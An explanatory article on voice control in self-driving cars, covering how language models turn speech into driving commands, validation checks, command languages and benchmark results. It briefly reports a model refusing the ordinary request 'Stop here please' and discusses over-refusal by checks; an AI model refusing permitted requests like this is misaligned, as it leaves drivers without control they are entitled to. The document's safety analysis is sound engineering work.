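# Voice-controlled vehicles: checking AI-generated instructions between a spoken request and vehicle action

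## From a spoken request to a moving car: the parts and the order of the checks

Voice control lets people tell a car what to do by speaking instead of using pedals, buttons or a touchscreen. Older voice assistants worked from fixed templates, so a driver had to say roughly the phrase the engineers had foreseen. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can handle free wording and several requests in one sentence. *DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026), a catalogue of the risks of in-car assistants that use these models, lists Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Tesla, Renault, General Motors and Volkswagen among the companies that have put language models into their cars or are working on it.

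In most voice-controlled cars, misunderstanding a request has minor consequences, such as playing the wrong song. The consequences can be more serious in a car that can also steer, brake and change lanes by itself, because a spoken request can change how the car moves. Language models interpret most such requests correctly but get some wrong, and nothing in their output marks the errors for the software that receives it. Engineers therefore have to decide what to put between the model's output and the car's controls.

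### The parts of the system

Before a spoken request reaches anything mechanical, speech recognition turns the sound into text, and a language model turns the text into something other software can act on, such as a function name with a value attached. One model can also do both jobs. *Modular Autonomy with Conversational Interaction* (Seegert, Moller and Betz, 2026) describes a prototype from the Technical University of Munich that sends the recorded speech straight to a language model in the cloud, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This saves a step but removes the separate transcript, which a later check could have used to compare the driver's words with the model's version of them.

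The request then reaches the driving system, the software that handles perception, planning and control. Perception uses data from cameras, radar or laser scanners to work out what is around the car, such as a lorry 40 metres ahead, a lane marking or a red light. Planning chooses the car's manoeuvres, path and speed within settings such as a maximum speed or a following distance. Control converts the chosen path into steering angles, throttle and braking, and keeps correcting them as the car moves.

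Autoware, the open-source driving software that the Munich prototype runs on, keeps these parts as separate modules. Other makers train one large network to go from camera image to movement. Tesla uses the phrase "end-to-end driving network" for FSD (Supervised), its driver assistance system, in an announcement quoted by the motoring site paultan.org in *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Such a network still has to perceive, plan and control in some sense, but it gives engineers fewer places to insert a check.

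A request can enter at almost any of these points. "Turn on the reading light" doesn't involve the driving system at all. A new destination goes to route planning, a speed limit or a lane change goes to the planner, and "that light is green" contradicts the output of perception. Only control should not take spoken requests, because they take too long to process. The Munich prototype needed 1.7 seconds on average to translate an instruction, during which a car at 90 km/h covers about 43 metres. Speech is fast enough for telling the car where and how to drive, but far too slow for the steering itself. Seegert and colleagues list "Emergency, stop now" among the things a passenger might say, but in any car with a brake pedal, it is better to use the pedal.

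### Four kinds of request

Cabin functions (lights, doors, windows, climate and music) are the oldest and largest group. A Xinhua report in 北京日报's *科技观察丨AI上车，让汽车学会“察言观色”* (2026) describes an owner who walks up with an armful of luggage and calls for the tailgate to open. The car is parked and recognises the owner's voiceprint, so the tailgate opens. The same words from a stranger, or at 100 km/h, should have no effect. Mistakes with cabin functions usually have minor consequences, but a Lynk & Co car in China crashed after a voice command switched off its headlights.

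Changing a planner setting affects how the car drives from then on. Seegert and colleagues call this configuration, and one of their examples is "Keep more distance to the car in front". A wrong setting may have no dramatic effect, but it stays in force, perhaps for an hour, and the driver may not connect the car's odd behaviour with something said at the start of the trip.

A single manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or overtaking, is over in seconds. In the Munich scheme, the passenger only starts the manoeuvre, and the driving software performs it subject to its own safety checks. Whether a lane change is safe depends on what is in the next lane at that moment.

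Corrections of what the car perceives are the most delicate of the four because they are meant to overrule the driving system. Seegert and colleagues intend them for cases such as a misread traffic light or a "ghost object" that makes the car stop for nothing. In their simulated test drive, the passenger said "The traffic light is green, you can go", and the car went, although the simulation showed red. Such a correction frees a stuck car if the passenger is right but sends it through a red light if the passenger is wrong, and the software cannot tell which is the case from its own perception of the scene.

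The Munich scheme has two further categories. Requests for information, such as the arrival time, don't affect the car's movement. Mission control covers setting destinations and starting or stopping the drive, but not how the car drives.

### Direct and validated execution

In direct execution, a model's interpretation of the spoken words determines the car's action with no independent check. Validated execution translates the words into an explicit behavioural constraint, which goes to the planner only after separate checks have accepted it. A behavioural constraint is a machine-readable limit or preference on how the car drives, with conditions for when it starts and ends. Engineers write it in a command language, a small formal language made for the purpose. Research prototypes use several such languages.

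The check's independence matters most here because, although a language model can refuse a bad request by itself, models vary widely in how often they do. Kumar and colleagues wrote one unsafe driving prompt for each of 129 risks and tested them on six models. On the technical risks, the most cautious model refused 58% of the prompts and the two least cautious refused 19%. These were small or older models, including GPT-4o-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the prompts were questions to an assistant, not orders to a planner, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The variation is still a problem for anyone who relies on refusal alone, because the car's safety would then depend on which model the carmaker had licensed.

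Validated execution has seven stages:

1. Translation writes the request down as a behavioural constraint, so that the planner never has to act on loose wording.
2. The syntax check tests whether the instruction is well formed in the command language, and stops output such as a speed without a unit or a function that the model has made up.
3. The semantic check tests whether a well-formed instruction makes sense in the situation and says what the speaker meant; the error here is a perfectly tidy instruction about the wrong lorry.
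4. The permission check tests whether this speaker may have this function operated by voice in the vehicle's present state, and keeps a child in the back from opening a door at speed.
5. The safety-rule check holds the instruction against fixed safety limits, traffic law and the predicted consequences of obeying, and stops requests that are clear, permitted and dangerous.
6. The conflict check looks for contradictions with other active instructions and with the driving system's own reading of the scene, so that the planner does not receive two orders it cannot both obey.
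7. Execution hands the accepted constraint to the planner, monitors it and ends it, which prevents a limit from outliving its reason.

The order depends mostly on what information each check requires. Nobody can judge whether an instruction is safe before knowing what it means, and there is little point in predicting the consequences of a request the speaker isn't allowed to make. The order isn't strict, however. Traffic changes within seconds, so the results of the safety-rule and conflict checks become outdated, and a careful system will run both again while the constraint is in force.

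The Munich prototype does part of this. A piece of software between the language model and Autoware carries out only actions that the engineers have mapped by hand, and only with values inside set bounds. Seegert and colleagues justify it by the risk of false interpretations, hallucinations (output that the model has invented) and malicious commands. They also criticise most existing systems for relying on simplified set-ups or leaving safety-critical decisions to the language model. One of their sample commands sets a maximum speed of 90 km/h. It consists of a category (configuration), an action (set a parameter), the parameter's name and the value 90.0. A bounds check would reject a value of 900, but it would accept 90 when the passenger had said 70, so a semantic check is also needed.

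Checks can fail in two ways. A false execute occurs when the system carries out a request it should have refused, questioned or handed back. An over-refusal occurs when it refuses a request it should have carried out. Adding checks tends to reduce false executes but increase over-refusals, and a driver who is refused too often will stop using the feature or learn to word requests so that they pass the checks.

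### One request, stage by stage

The following example and its figures are invented. A driver is on a motorway at 110 km/h, with the driving system switched on and a lorry ahead, and says, "Keep further back from that lorry and don't go over 90 until we leave the motorway."

| Stage | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Sound from the microphone at the driver's seat | The sentence as text |
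| Translation | The text, the car's speed, the road type, the vehicles that perception is tracking | Two constraints: a gap of at least 2.5 seconds to the lorry ahead, and a speed of at most 90 km/h, both ending at the motorway exit |
| Syntax check | The two constraints | Pass: known functions, numbers with units, a start and an end |
| Semantic check | The constraints, the driver's words, the scene | Pass: only one lorry fits "that lorry", and the new gap is longer than the present one |
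| Permission check | The constraints, the speaker's seat, the state of the car | Pass: the driver may change gap and speed by voice while moving |
| Safety-rule check | The constraints, speed limits, the predicted motion of nearby traffic | Pass on one condition: the car slows down gradually, because of traffic behind |
| Conflict check | The constraints, other active instructions, the current scene | Pass: nothing contradicts them |
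| Execution | The accepted constraints and the condition | The car drops back and slows; the driver hears a confirmation; both limits end at the exit |

The driver's sentence is ordinary, but it leaves much unspecified. "Further back" gives no distance. "That lorry" depends on where the driver is looking, and the request doesn't say what should happen to the longer gap once the lorry turns off and a van takes its place. "90" has no unit. In a British car it could mean miles per hour, which would put the cap above the legal limit and make it useless. The closing words may apply to the speed alone or to the distance as well. The table applies them to both, which is a reasonable guess. Under direct execution the car might well respond in the same way, but the guesses would be made inside the model, where no other software could inspect them before the car acted.

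### What drivers could do by voice in late 2026

Tesla's voice control still does not extend to driving. The company added Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI firm xAI, to its cars in July 2025. According to Electrek (2026), Grok could not operate any part of the vehicle at that point. It later gained control of navigation, and the Summer Update of 2026 added phone calls, music, climate and the glovebox. The copy of Tesla's release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* lists much the same functions, plus a search of the car's control panel.

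The Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying the public in Austin in September 2026. Passengers have been able to control the climate and music by voice from the start. Since October they have also been able to ask Grok to fill an Amazon basket or send an email during the ride, according to Infobae's *Tesla activó un asistente de IA que hace compras y envía mensajes* (2026).

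In June 2026 Musk said that owners would be able to give FSD spoken directions such as "turn right here" or "drop us off here". Electrek quoted his estimate of "about 3 months or so", which the Australian site techAU (2026) took to mean late September. In July an owner asked for the same feature on X, and Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied "Working on it". At that time, drivers could sometimes get FSD to take a different turning by indicating early, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026). When the promised date arrived, Tesla was still working on a closer link between Grok and FSD, according to the Israeli news site סרוגים in *טסלה משלבת את Grok ברכב*.

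Version 15 of FSD began to reach its first customers on November 21. The release notes, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), include better pothole detection and a mode for cars with a bicycle rack, but not voice direction. Musk said that drivers can now send the car to a point by tapping it on the screen, although one early owner found that this worked only after switching FSD off. In early December, Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reported that a follow-up release should let drivers point the car to an exact spot.

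The notes for a major version don't mention the promised feature, so it does not appear to have shipped. Tesla may be running a limited test, but it would be odd to leave out a feature Musk had advertised.

Drivers in China can already direct their cars by voice. In November 2026, the carmaker Li Auto released two software updates that extend its "VLA command" feature. VLA stands for vision-language-action, a type of model that takes in camera images and words and outputs driving actions. With one update, cars accept compound instructions, such as going to the underground car park first and then pulling over by the lift lobby in zone C4, according to IT之家's *理想汽车 OTA 8.7.0 开启推送*. A driver wearing Li Auto's smart glasses can also tell the car which parking space to take, such as "the space on the left". The other update brought compound instructions to the company's newer models and let people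 choose a parking space by voice from outside the car, according to IT之家's *理想汽车 OTA 9.2.0 开启推送*.

Both updates also added a step for unclear requests. When the driver says "go to the lane next to us", the car asks whether to go left or right. This covers part of a semantic check, since the car no longer has to guess a side. The question alone does not provide validated execution, because "left" can be a clear answer even when a motorcycle is coming up in the left lane.

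## Acting on the words directly: how it works and where it fails

Direct execution takes two forms. In the older one, a language model writes a short script or picks planner settings, and the car runs the result. In the newer one, a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns the words and camera images directly into a path for the car. Other software could read a script before the car acts on it, but a VLA produces no such text because it handles both the request and the driving in one calculation.

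### Scripts and settings: Talk2Drive

Researchers at Purdue University built Talk2Drive, an early system of the first form, and tried it in a Lexus running Autoware (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*). Speech recognition turns the driver's words into text, which goes to GPT-4 in the cloud. GPT-4 also receives a few plain sentences about the scene (the speed limit, the weather, the speed of the vehicle in front), some worked examples of good responses, and the driver's earlier requests and comments. It sends back a few lines of code for the car to run. One sample sets a target speed of 40 and adjusts how far ahead the steering controller looks along the path.

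Talk2Drive did check the code before running it. Software ignored malformed code and rejected unsuitable values, such as a speed above the legal limit. That amounts to a syntax check and a small part of a safety-rule check, so Talk2Drive isn't purely direct execution. But Cui and colleagues describe no test of whether the code matched the driver's words, whether the speaker was allowed to make the request, or whether the request contradicted an earlier one. If a driver had asked for a gentler ride and GPT-4 had raised the speed from 40 to 55 in a 60 zone, the code would probably have passed.

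The last safeguard was a person in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows* (2024) adds that the language models assisted the car through its existing features rather than driving it. GPT-4 could speed the car up or slow it down, while ordinary software kept it in its lane.

### One network from words to path

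VLAs go further. The one in *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is built on a small language model that can also read images. It takes the front camera image and the instruction and generates a sequence of tokens, the units a language model normally uses to build sentences. Here each token stands for one of 2,048 small movements of the car, and ten tokens cover the next 2.5 seconds. Another part of the network predicts the line to steer along, and conventional controllers convert the movements and the line into steering and speed.

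The request "Keep further back from that lorry" would affect which movements such a model picks, but it would never appear as a value that a checker could read, such as a gap of 2.5 seconds. Older driving systems sent each route command through a planner with fixed rules, which weighed it against traffic lights and pedestrians before the car acted. As Xie and colleagues point out, a VLA has to learn from examples when to follow an instruction and when to wait.

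Carmakers are already adopting these models. Xie and colleagues name Li Auto and NVIDIA, which is bringing its Alpamayo model to the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Production cars may well have checks around the model that the research versions lack.

### The case for direct execution

People often don't phrase their wishes as commands. One participant in the Talk2Drive trials said "I feel a bit motion-sick right now", which contains no speed, manoeuvre or keyword, but a taxi driver would slow down on hearing it. Ziran Wang, who led the Purdue work, similarly says that a taxi driver knows what a passenger in a hurry wants without being told which route to take. Autoware's *Driving by Conversation* argues that carmakers' fixed modes, such as "sport" and "eco", cannot capture a request to drive more gently because the passenger is tired.

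Engineers who write a command language have to foresee what people will ask for. In July 2026, a Tesla owner asked to be able to direct the car by voice to "the white house on the left, just past that SUV", according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Slips*. A command language would need terms for houses, colours, types of vehicle and "just past", and it would need more when someone asked for the house with the blue gate. A model given images of the street and trained on millions of captioned pictures might handle both requests.

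Some evidence suggests that instructions about the scene can make driving safer. In *Vision and Language*, Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) gave a path-planning model passenger-style instructions that referred to things in view. The instructions suppressed rare but severe planning failures and helped in ambiguous situations. However, Greer and colleagues treat such an instruction as an explicit constraint on planning, and warn that when language acts directly on low-level driving, a misinterpretation can affect the car immediately.

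Another engineering argument for acting on the words directly is that errors can build up wherever separate modules connect. A single network trained on a great deal of driving avoids those connections, but adding a translation step brings one back.

### Talk2Drive's results and a second look

Cui and colleagues measured success by how often people took over from the car, and compared Talk2Drive with a system that reacted to keywords such as "accelerate" or "left". Participants didn't know which system they had. On the test highway, people using the keyword system took over in 33% of trials after direct commands and in 77% after mild hints such as the one about motion sickness. People using Talk2Drive took over in 7% and 31%. Across all scenarios, Cui and colleagues reported 75.9% fewer takeovers with Talk2Drive.

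That was an impressive result for 2023, but it mainly measures satisfaction. A takeover counted when the person found the car's behaviour unsatisfactory, whether or not it was dangerous. The detailed figures don't support Purdue University's report that the car outperformed all the baseline values for a safe and comfortable ride. Cui and colleagues took 1.5 seconds as the safe minimum for time to collision, the time before two vehicles would hit each other if neither reacted. When the car did not yield at an intersection, its average time to collision was 0.94 seconds, against 1.14 for human drivers. However, the car accelerated more gently than human drivers in every scenario, and its combined score for safety and comfort was always higher than theirs.

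A successor put a smaller model inside the car, so it no longer depended on a mobile connection. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) reports that takeovers after indirect instructions fell from 36% of trips in a car on its default settings to 8% with the new system. This mostly shows that people prefer a car that responds to them.

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (June 2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover examined Talk2Drive as safety engineers. They ran its published code with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. For each model, they spoke 30 commands into a laptop microphone, ten each for highways, intersections and parking, and the model chose a script for the car.

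The first problem was slow responses. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds on average to turn speech into a script, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 95 metres. Gemini's slowest response took 105 seconds, long enough to travel more than three kilometres at that speed. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest at 1.8 seconds, but when the driver said "Stop here please", it replied that it could not assist with that request.

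Some of the other errors began in speech recognition. In the Claude Opus 4.5 run, it returned an empty text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model still chose a lane change, but to the left. In the GPT-5.2 run, it transcribed a sentence about leaving easily after an event in Welsh, and the model still chose the exit script, which happened to be right.

The models chose the same script as a keyword system in 57% to 70% of cases. The keyword system made odd choices too, so this agreement does not measure accuracy. For "Please speed up" on the highway, it and all four models chose a change to the left lane. Feakins and colleagues present the 30 commands as proof that such failures can happen, and don't claim to know how often. A newer model would probably not refuse to stop, and faster ones will shorten the delay. But a better model does not solve the empty transcript problem,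 because the missing words never reach it, so the system needs a simple test before the model runs.

### How well driving models follow ordinary instructions

A VLA that drives well may still be ignoring the passenger. If the car turns left after someone says "turn left", it may have been about to turn left anyway. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests for this by putting a model into the same traffic scene twice and changing only the instruction, for example from "turn left" to "go straight on". Both manoeuvres are possible, and the model passes the pair only if it carries out each one when asked. A model that always turns left would follow half of the individual instructions but pass none of the pairs.

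You et al. built 64 pairs of instructions in the driving simulator CARLA and wrote each instruction in three wordings, making 384 test drives per model. The tasks ranged from lane changes to parking in a named space, and a privileged test program had already shown that both instructions in every pair were achievable. Of the six main models, LMDrive did best on single instructions, fully carrying out 12%, but it completed no pairs. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each completed 8% of single instructions and 1% of pairs. In 93% of the successes across all six models, the model failed the other instruction in the pair.

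The driving scores did not reveal this problem. In a second set of tests, on scenes reconstructed from real recordings, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road, and scored 97 out of 100 for progress along the intended path. But it completed none of the 30 pairs, and the paths it took under opposite instructions were typically 15 centimetres apart.

The strict scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. For example, a request to hold a certain speed counts as carried out only if the car holds that speed over the whole marked stretch. Under looser criteria, SimLingo carried out 49% of the single instructions in CARLA and 36% of the pairs. The results also depend on the software that connects each model to the simulator, and some of the models were trained on real-world driving rather than in CARLA. Even so, drivers will not trust a car with much if it follows their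 instructions only half the time.

Wording also matters. No model in CARLA completed both halves of a pair in all three wordings. Robot arms that run on VLAs have the same weakness. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Cui, 2026; not the Cui of Talk2Drive) reports that one arm turned on a stove every time it was told to "switch on the stove", but 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". In the same paper, a language model rewrote each instruction according to ten to twenty rules before the robot received it, which raised success on new tasks by 16% to 27% in relative terms.

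### What happens when the instruction is unsafe

You et al. also tested six requests that a car should not carry out as given. Two asked the car to park in an occupied space. The others asked it to overtake unsafely, follow less than a second behind another vehicle, drive at 14 metres per second or more where the speed limit was lower, and cut in unsafely. Across the six main models, the cars did what was asked in only 3 of 36 drives, but they drove safely in only 7, five of them with LMDrive. SimLingo obeyed none of the six requests but did not drive safely in any of those drives.

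The low rate of obedience is therefore poor evidence of judgement, because models that seldom follow good instructions will seldom follow bad ones either. When the right response was to do something else, such as a safer version of the request, every model failed. But the set has only six cases per model, so one different outcome shifts a score by 17 percentage points. It also contains no harmless versions of the same requests, so it cannot show whether LMDrive recognised danger or seldom follows instructions of any kind.

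Xie and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing obedience and caution separately. For obedience, they emptied the simulated roads of traffic and turned every light green, which removed any reason to refuse an instruction. For caution, they used 150 routes and gave an unsafe instruction just as a hazard arose. In one case, the instruction was "stay in your lane and keep speed at 8 m/s ignoring other factors" while an obstacle blocked the lane.

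They compared their own model with three versions of SimLingo. One was the standard version, and the other two added a tag before the instruction, one putting obedience first and the other safety.

| Model | Safe instructions followed on empty roads | Collisions on 150 routes with unsafe instructions | Those routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, standard | 52.4% | 66 | 36.7% |
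| SimLingo, obedience first | 55.6% | 166 | 12.7% |
| SimLingo, safety first | 55.6% | 60 | 38.0% |
| SafeDriveVLA | 83.0% | 38 | 67.3% |

Telling SimLingo to put obedience first raised its score on safe instructions by three percentage points, but it also raised collisions from 66 to 166, more than one per route. The safety tag hardly helped. No version of SimLingo completed a spoken lane change on the empty roads, although its developers had reported a score of 83% for lane changes. Their test evaluated only the predicted path and did not have the car drive it.

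SafeDriveVLA adds two components to its driving model. The first makes the model output one of three labels before it chooses any movement: follow the instruction, follow it cautiously, or override it. The second is a network that predicts what the scene would look like if the car obeyed at once. The labels improved safety most, cutting traffic violations from 47 to 10, while the predictions improved obedience most. These additions don't account for all of the advantage over SimLingo, because the same model without either had only 46 collisions. SafeDriveVLA's 38 collisions are still a lot, and Xie and colleagues state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

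Two details of SafeDriveVLA weaken the general case for direct execution. To decide which manoeuvre to imagine, the system matches the instruction against a list of known phrases, so it again relies on a hand-made vocabulary. The model also handles speed requests poorly, missing the requested speed by an average of 4.3 metres per second (about 15 km/h), while SimLingo missed by less than 2. Without either addition the model missed by 2.6, and most of the increase came with the labels, which made it more cautious. For a request like "don't go over 90", sending a plain number straight to the planner would work better.

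### Turning the instruction down: Cartender

A model could also learn to give an instruction less weight when the scene doesn't allow it. *Cartender* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a project of Li Auto and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, trains a gate to do this. The gate is a number between 0 and 1, calculated by multiplying the model's confidence about which manoeuvre the words ask for by its estimate of how likely the scene is to allow that manoeuvre. If the model is 90% sure that the driver wants a left turn but estimates only a 20% chance that the road permits one, the gate is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

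Cartender builds a path in small steps. At each step it calculates one update that ignores the instruction and one that uses it, and combines them:

update = without instruction + gate × (with instruction − without instruction)

When the gate is at 0, the car drives as if nobody had spoken, and at 1 the instruction has its full effect. In tests on recorded scenes, the gate reduced the share of infeasible instructions that were executed ("false executes") from 53.4% to 14.2%. In a separate test, the share of feasible instructions that were fulfilled also fell, from 61.6% to 43.8%.

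Chen and colleagues also averaged the share of feasible requests fulfilled and the share of infeasible ones left alone. This score rose from 54.1% without a gate to 64.8% with one. A gate fixed at the same value for every request, regardless of the scene, reached 61.9%, so by this measure most of the benefit came from giving every request less weight. The scene-based gate did only slightly better because it misjudged many requests. With a cut-off at 0.5, it would miss about a quarter of the infeasible requests, and about a quarter of those it flagged would be feasible.

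The gate also helps the system follow feasible instructions. On pairs of feasible instructions for the same scene, the full system carried out both in 57% of cases, compared with 42% for a version without the gate. However, all these results come from recordings, where other traffic cannot react to what the car does.

### What an explicit constraint adds and what it costs

Suppose a passenger says "go left here", and the system records this as one lane change to the left, to begin within ten seconds or not at all. Separate software can check that constraint against the passenger's words and the traffic in the next lane before the car acts on it. It can also refuse the instruction and give a reason. Cartender's gate can only weaken an instruction, not refuse it. If the car then carries straight on, the passenger cannot tell whether it misheard, declined or is waiting for a gap.

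After a crash, investigators could read in the log which constraint the car had accepted and when. With direct execution by a VLA, they could have the sound, the pictures and the path, but no record of how the model got from the first two to the third. Some models write out their reasoning, but that is a weak substitute, because Greer and colleagues cite earlier work in which plausible reasoning accompanied an unsafe path.

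A constraint is also easier to withdraw than an instruction given directly to a VLA. When the driver says "forget the lorry", the software deletes one entry and the planner goes back to its normal gap. An engineer can delete an instruction from a VLA's input, but the effect is hard to foresee. When Chen and colleagues did this, the predicted path moved by 6 centimetres in one model and 2.5 metres in another.

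Translation also has drawbacks. Somebody has to write and maintain the command language, and sensible requests that don't fit it will fail. The request about the white house past the SUV may be one of them. Translation can also introduce errors, such as a well-formed constraint that refers to the wrong lorry. The language model causes most of the delay under either approach, so delay is a weaker objection to translation than it seems. GPT-4 took about 1.6 seconds per command in Talk2Drive, nearly the same as the translation step in the Munich prototype.

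Carmakers who want to keep their VLA could check its path instead of the request. Cartender already rejects paths that break limits on motion and comfort, and other software could reject those that lead to a collision. Such a check would stop the car from moving left into a motorcycle, but it would allow a safe move to the left when the passenger had asked to go right, because the path contains no record of the request.

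Constraints are hardest to impose on cars whose driving system is one large network. A limit of 90 km/h is easy to apply in a planner that has a setting for maximum speed. If a network has no such setting, engineers would have to train it to obey constraints or enforce them on its output.

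## Translating the request into constraints on driving

The choice of command language affects every later step of validated execution. If the language has a term for a speed limit, "don't go over 90" becomes a number that simple software can compare with the legal limit. If it has no term for a particular vehicle, a request to keep a longer gap to "that lorry" becomes a request about "the vehicle ahead", and the car will keep the longer gap to whatever is in front of it.

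### How much the language should express

A command language can consist of only three commands. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reduce each spoken request to "fast", "comfort" or "stop", and trained a simulated car to drive accordingly. Having three options leaves the model little room for error, but "don't go over 90" could at best become "comfort", which does not limit the speed to 90.

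At the other extreme, the language model in *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* writes scripts that schedule several motion planners during the drive. Scripts can express far more, but checking one requires working out what a whole program will do, which is much harder than comparing two numbers.

Most requests about driving need something in between, and many need a beginning and an end. According to *doPlan* (2026), a dataset that matches passengers' instructions to long stretches of recorded driving, instructions cover very different lengths of time. As cars take over individual manoeuvres, passengers may increasingly express goals, preferences and contingencies instead. The lorry request is an example, since it sets two limits and specifies when they should end.

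### μDrive: rules that start and stop

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *μDrive*, borrowed the structure of their language from IFTTT, a service that links apps through rules of the form "if this, then that". A μDrive program consists of one or more rules, and each rule has up to five parts:

- a name
- a trigger, which is the event that starts the rule
- conditions, which must all hold when the trigger occurs (optional)
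- one or more actions, which change planner settings
- an exit trigger, which is the event that ends the rule (optional)

An IFTTT rule acts once, but the actions of a μDrive rule stay in force until the exit event. The following rule, made up for illustration, lowers the maximum speed by 10 km/h when it starts to rain on a motorway:

```
rule "Slower on wet motorways"
trigger
  rain_started
condition
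  is_motorway
then
  decrease_max_speed(10)
until
  rain_stopped
end
```

The rule looks right, but it does not start if the rain began before the car joined the motorway, because the condition was false when the trigger occurred.

Events and conditions cover weather, obstacles, signals and roads. There are about 60 actions, from `max_speed` and `follow_dist` (the distance to a moving vehicle ahead) to parking in a named space. A rider can also issue any action immediately, without a rule. Some actions depend on others, as `speed_range` only takes effect if `check_traj`, which turns on checks of the planned path, is set to true. A model that wrote `speed_range` without `check_traj` would produce a valid program with no effect.

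Wang and colleagues built μDrive into Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving software. They expected people to write the rules and left language models for future work.

### AutoIR: settings inside the driving software

Song, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Autoware.Flex*, extended Autoware so that a passenger can change its settings by speaking. Their language, AutoIR, names the part of Autoware to change. A program gives the module (such as planning), the node (one of the small programs that make up the module), the parameter and its new value. In one test, the passenger said "Keep a larger distance from him" about a pedestrian, and the model wrote:

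```
moduleSelect: planning
nodeSelect: behavior_velocity_planner_node
paramSelect: stop_margin
configAction: 3.0
```

A fifth field, the timer, sets how long the instruction lasts, after which the software restores the old value. In a car park test, a real vehicle stopped one metre from a pedestrian by default and about three metres away after the instruction. The passenger had not mentioned three metres, so that figure came from the translation.

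AutoIR gives access to settings deep inside the driving system, including some that switch parts of it off. When a passenger in a simulation said "The traffic light seems broken, ignore it", the resulting program set a flag in the traffic light classifier to FALSE. This was correct because the simulated light was stuck on red. Autoware.Flex checks every program against a set of safety rules before running it, but a mistranslation into a language with this much access could disable something the passenger never mentioned.

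AutoIR programs contain no conditions and end only when the timer runs out. For a request such as "until we leave the motorway", the model would have to guess a number of minutes from the route and the traffic.

### The Munich language: kinds of request

Seegert and colleagues deliberately kept the names of software modules out of their language. They organised it around their five categories of request:

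| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Questions about the car or the trip | "What is the current speed limit?" |
| Mission control | Destination, starting and stopping the drive | "Start driving autonomously" |
| Configuration | Lasting preferences | "Accelerate less aggressive" |
| Cooperation | Single manoeuvres | "Turn right when it's possible" |
| Intervention | Corrections of what the car perceives or decides | "The traffic light is green" |

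Their sample command for a maximum speed of 90 km/h happens to cover half of the lorry request:

```
command_type: CONFIG
action: SET_PARAM
parameters:
  - name: max_vel
    value: 90.0
```

The category helps the later checks because a carmaker can require more evidence for an intervention than for a question about the speed limit. However, the format has no field for when a command starts or ends. Unless someone adds an end point to the action's parameters, the limit of 90 stays in force until another command changes it.

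None of the three languages controls the steering wheel or pedals directly, but all of them can make the car ignore a traffic light or sign. μDrive does this with an action called `comply_signs`, which Wang and colleagues describe as possibly dangerous in general but useful in emergencies. A model can write only orders that the language can express, however badly it misunderstands a request, so a stricter language prevents such orders by leaving them out. The one in *MILD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is limited to advice to the driver, driving modes, following gaps and comfort functions such as heating, and the human driver keeps authority over the vehicle.

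### When the driving software changes

AutoIR programs depend on Autoware's internal names, which developers change. One sample program sets `use_opposite_lane` to TRUE so that the vehicle can pass a traffic cone using the oncoming lane. According to Autoware's *Tuning planning*, the equivalent setting in Autoware 2.0 is `use_lane_type`, with the text value `opposite_direction_lane`. Renaming the setting would not fix the old program, because TRUE is no longer a valid value. The modules have also changed. Autoware's *Obstacle Cruise Planner* describes one package that handled stopping, slowing down and following, whereas version 2.0 has a separate module for each.

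A missing name at least produces an error message. It would be worse if a name stayed the same but its effect changed. Suppose a new version of Autoware applied `stop_margin` only to stop lines. The program for the pedestrian would still run without an error, and the car would stop one metre away.

With the Munich language, engineers rewrite the hand-made mapping between commands and Autoware settings after an update, but the language, the examples and the test sentences stay the same. With AutoIR, they would also have to revise the examples and then test the translation again.

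μDrive also hides the details of the driving software, but Wang and colleagues found that this only goes so far. They had to extend Apollo considerably, because it offered drivers hardly any way to influence its behaviour during a trip. Even the extended version lacked some functions. One test program correctly ordered the car to switch on its fog lights, and nothing happened, because Apollo's model of the vehicle did not support fog lights. The software that carries out commands should therefore report any it cannot execute, or the driver will believe that an order has taken effect.

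### From a sentence to a program

Much of what people say in a car is not addressed to it. In Autoware.Flex, a language model first decides whether a sentence is a driving instruction, using a prompt with a few worked examples. It classified 99% of sentences correctly, compared with 92% without the examples. But 170 of the 200 test sentences were driving instructions, so a filter that let everything through would have scored 85%. In a family car, the proportions would be roughly reversed. If a filter wrongly accepted 1% of ordinary sentences, a family that spoke 300 of them an hour would give the car three unintended instructions an hour. Requiring a wake word or a button press would prevent most of these.

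The model also needs to know what the car is doing, since "a bit faster" depends on the current speed. The Munich prototype supplies information including the speed, the speed limit, the operating mode and the remaining distance. Leaving this information out barely reduced accuracy in its tests, but most of the test instructions did not depend on the situation. The lorry request does, because a model that didn't know the current gap could choose a "longer" one that was shorter.

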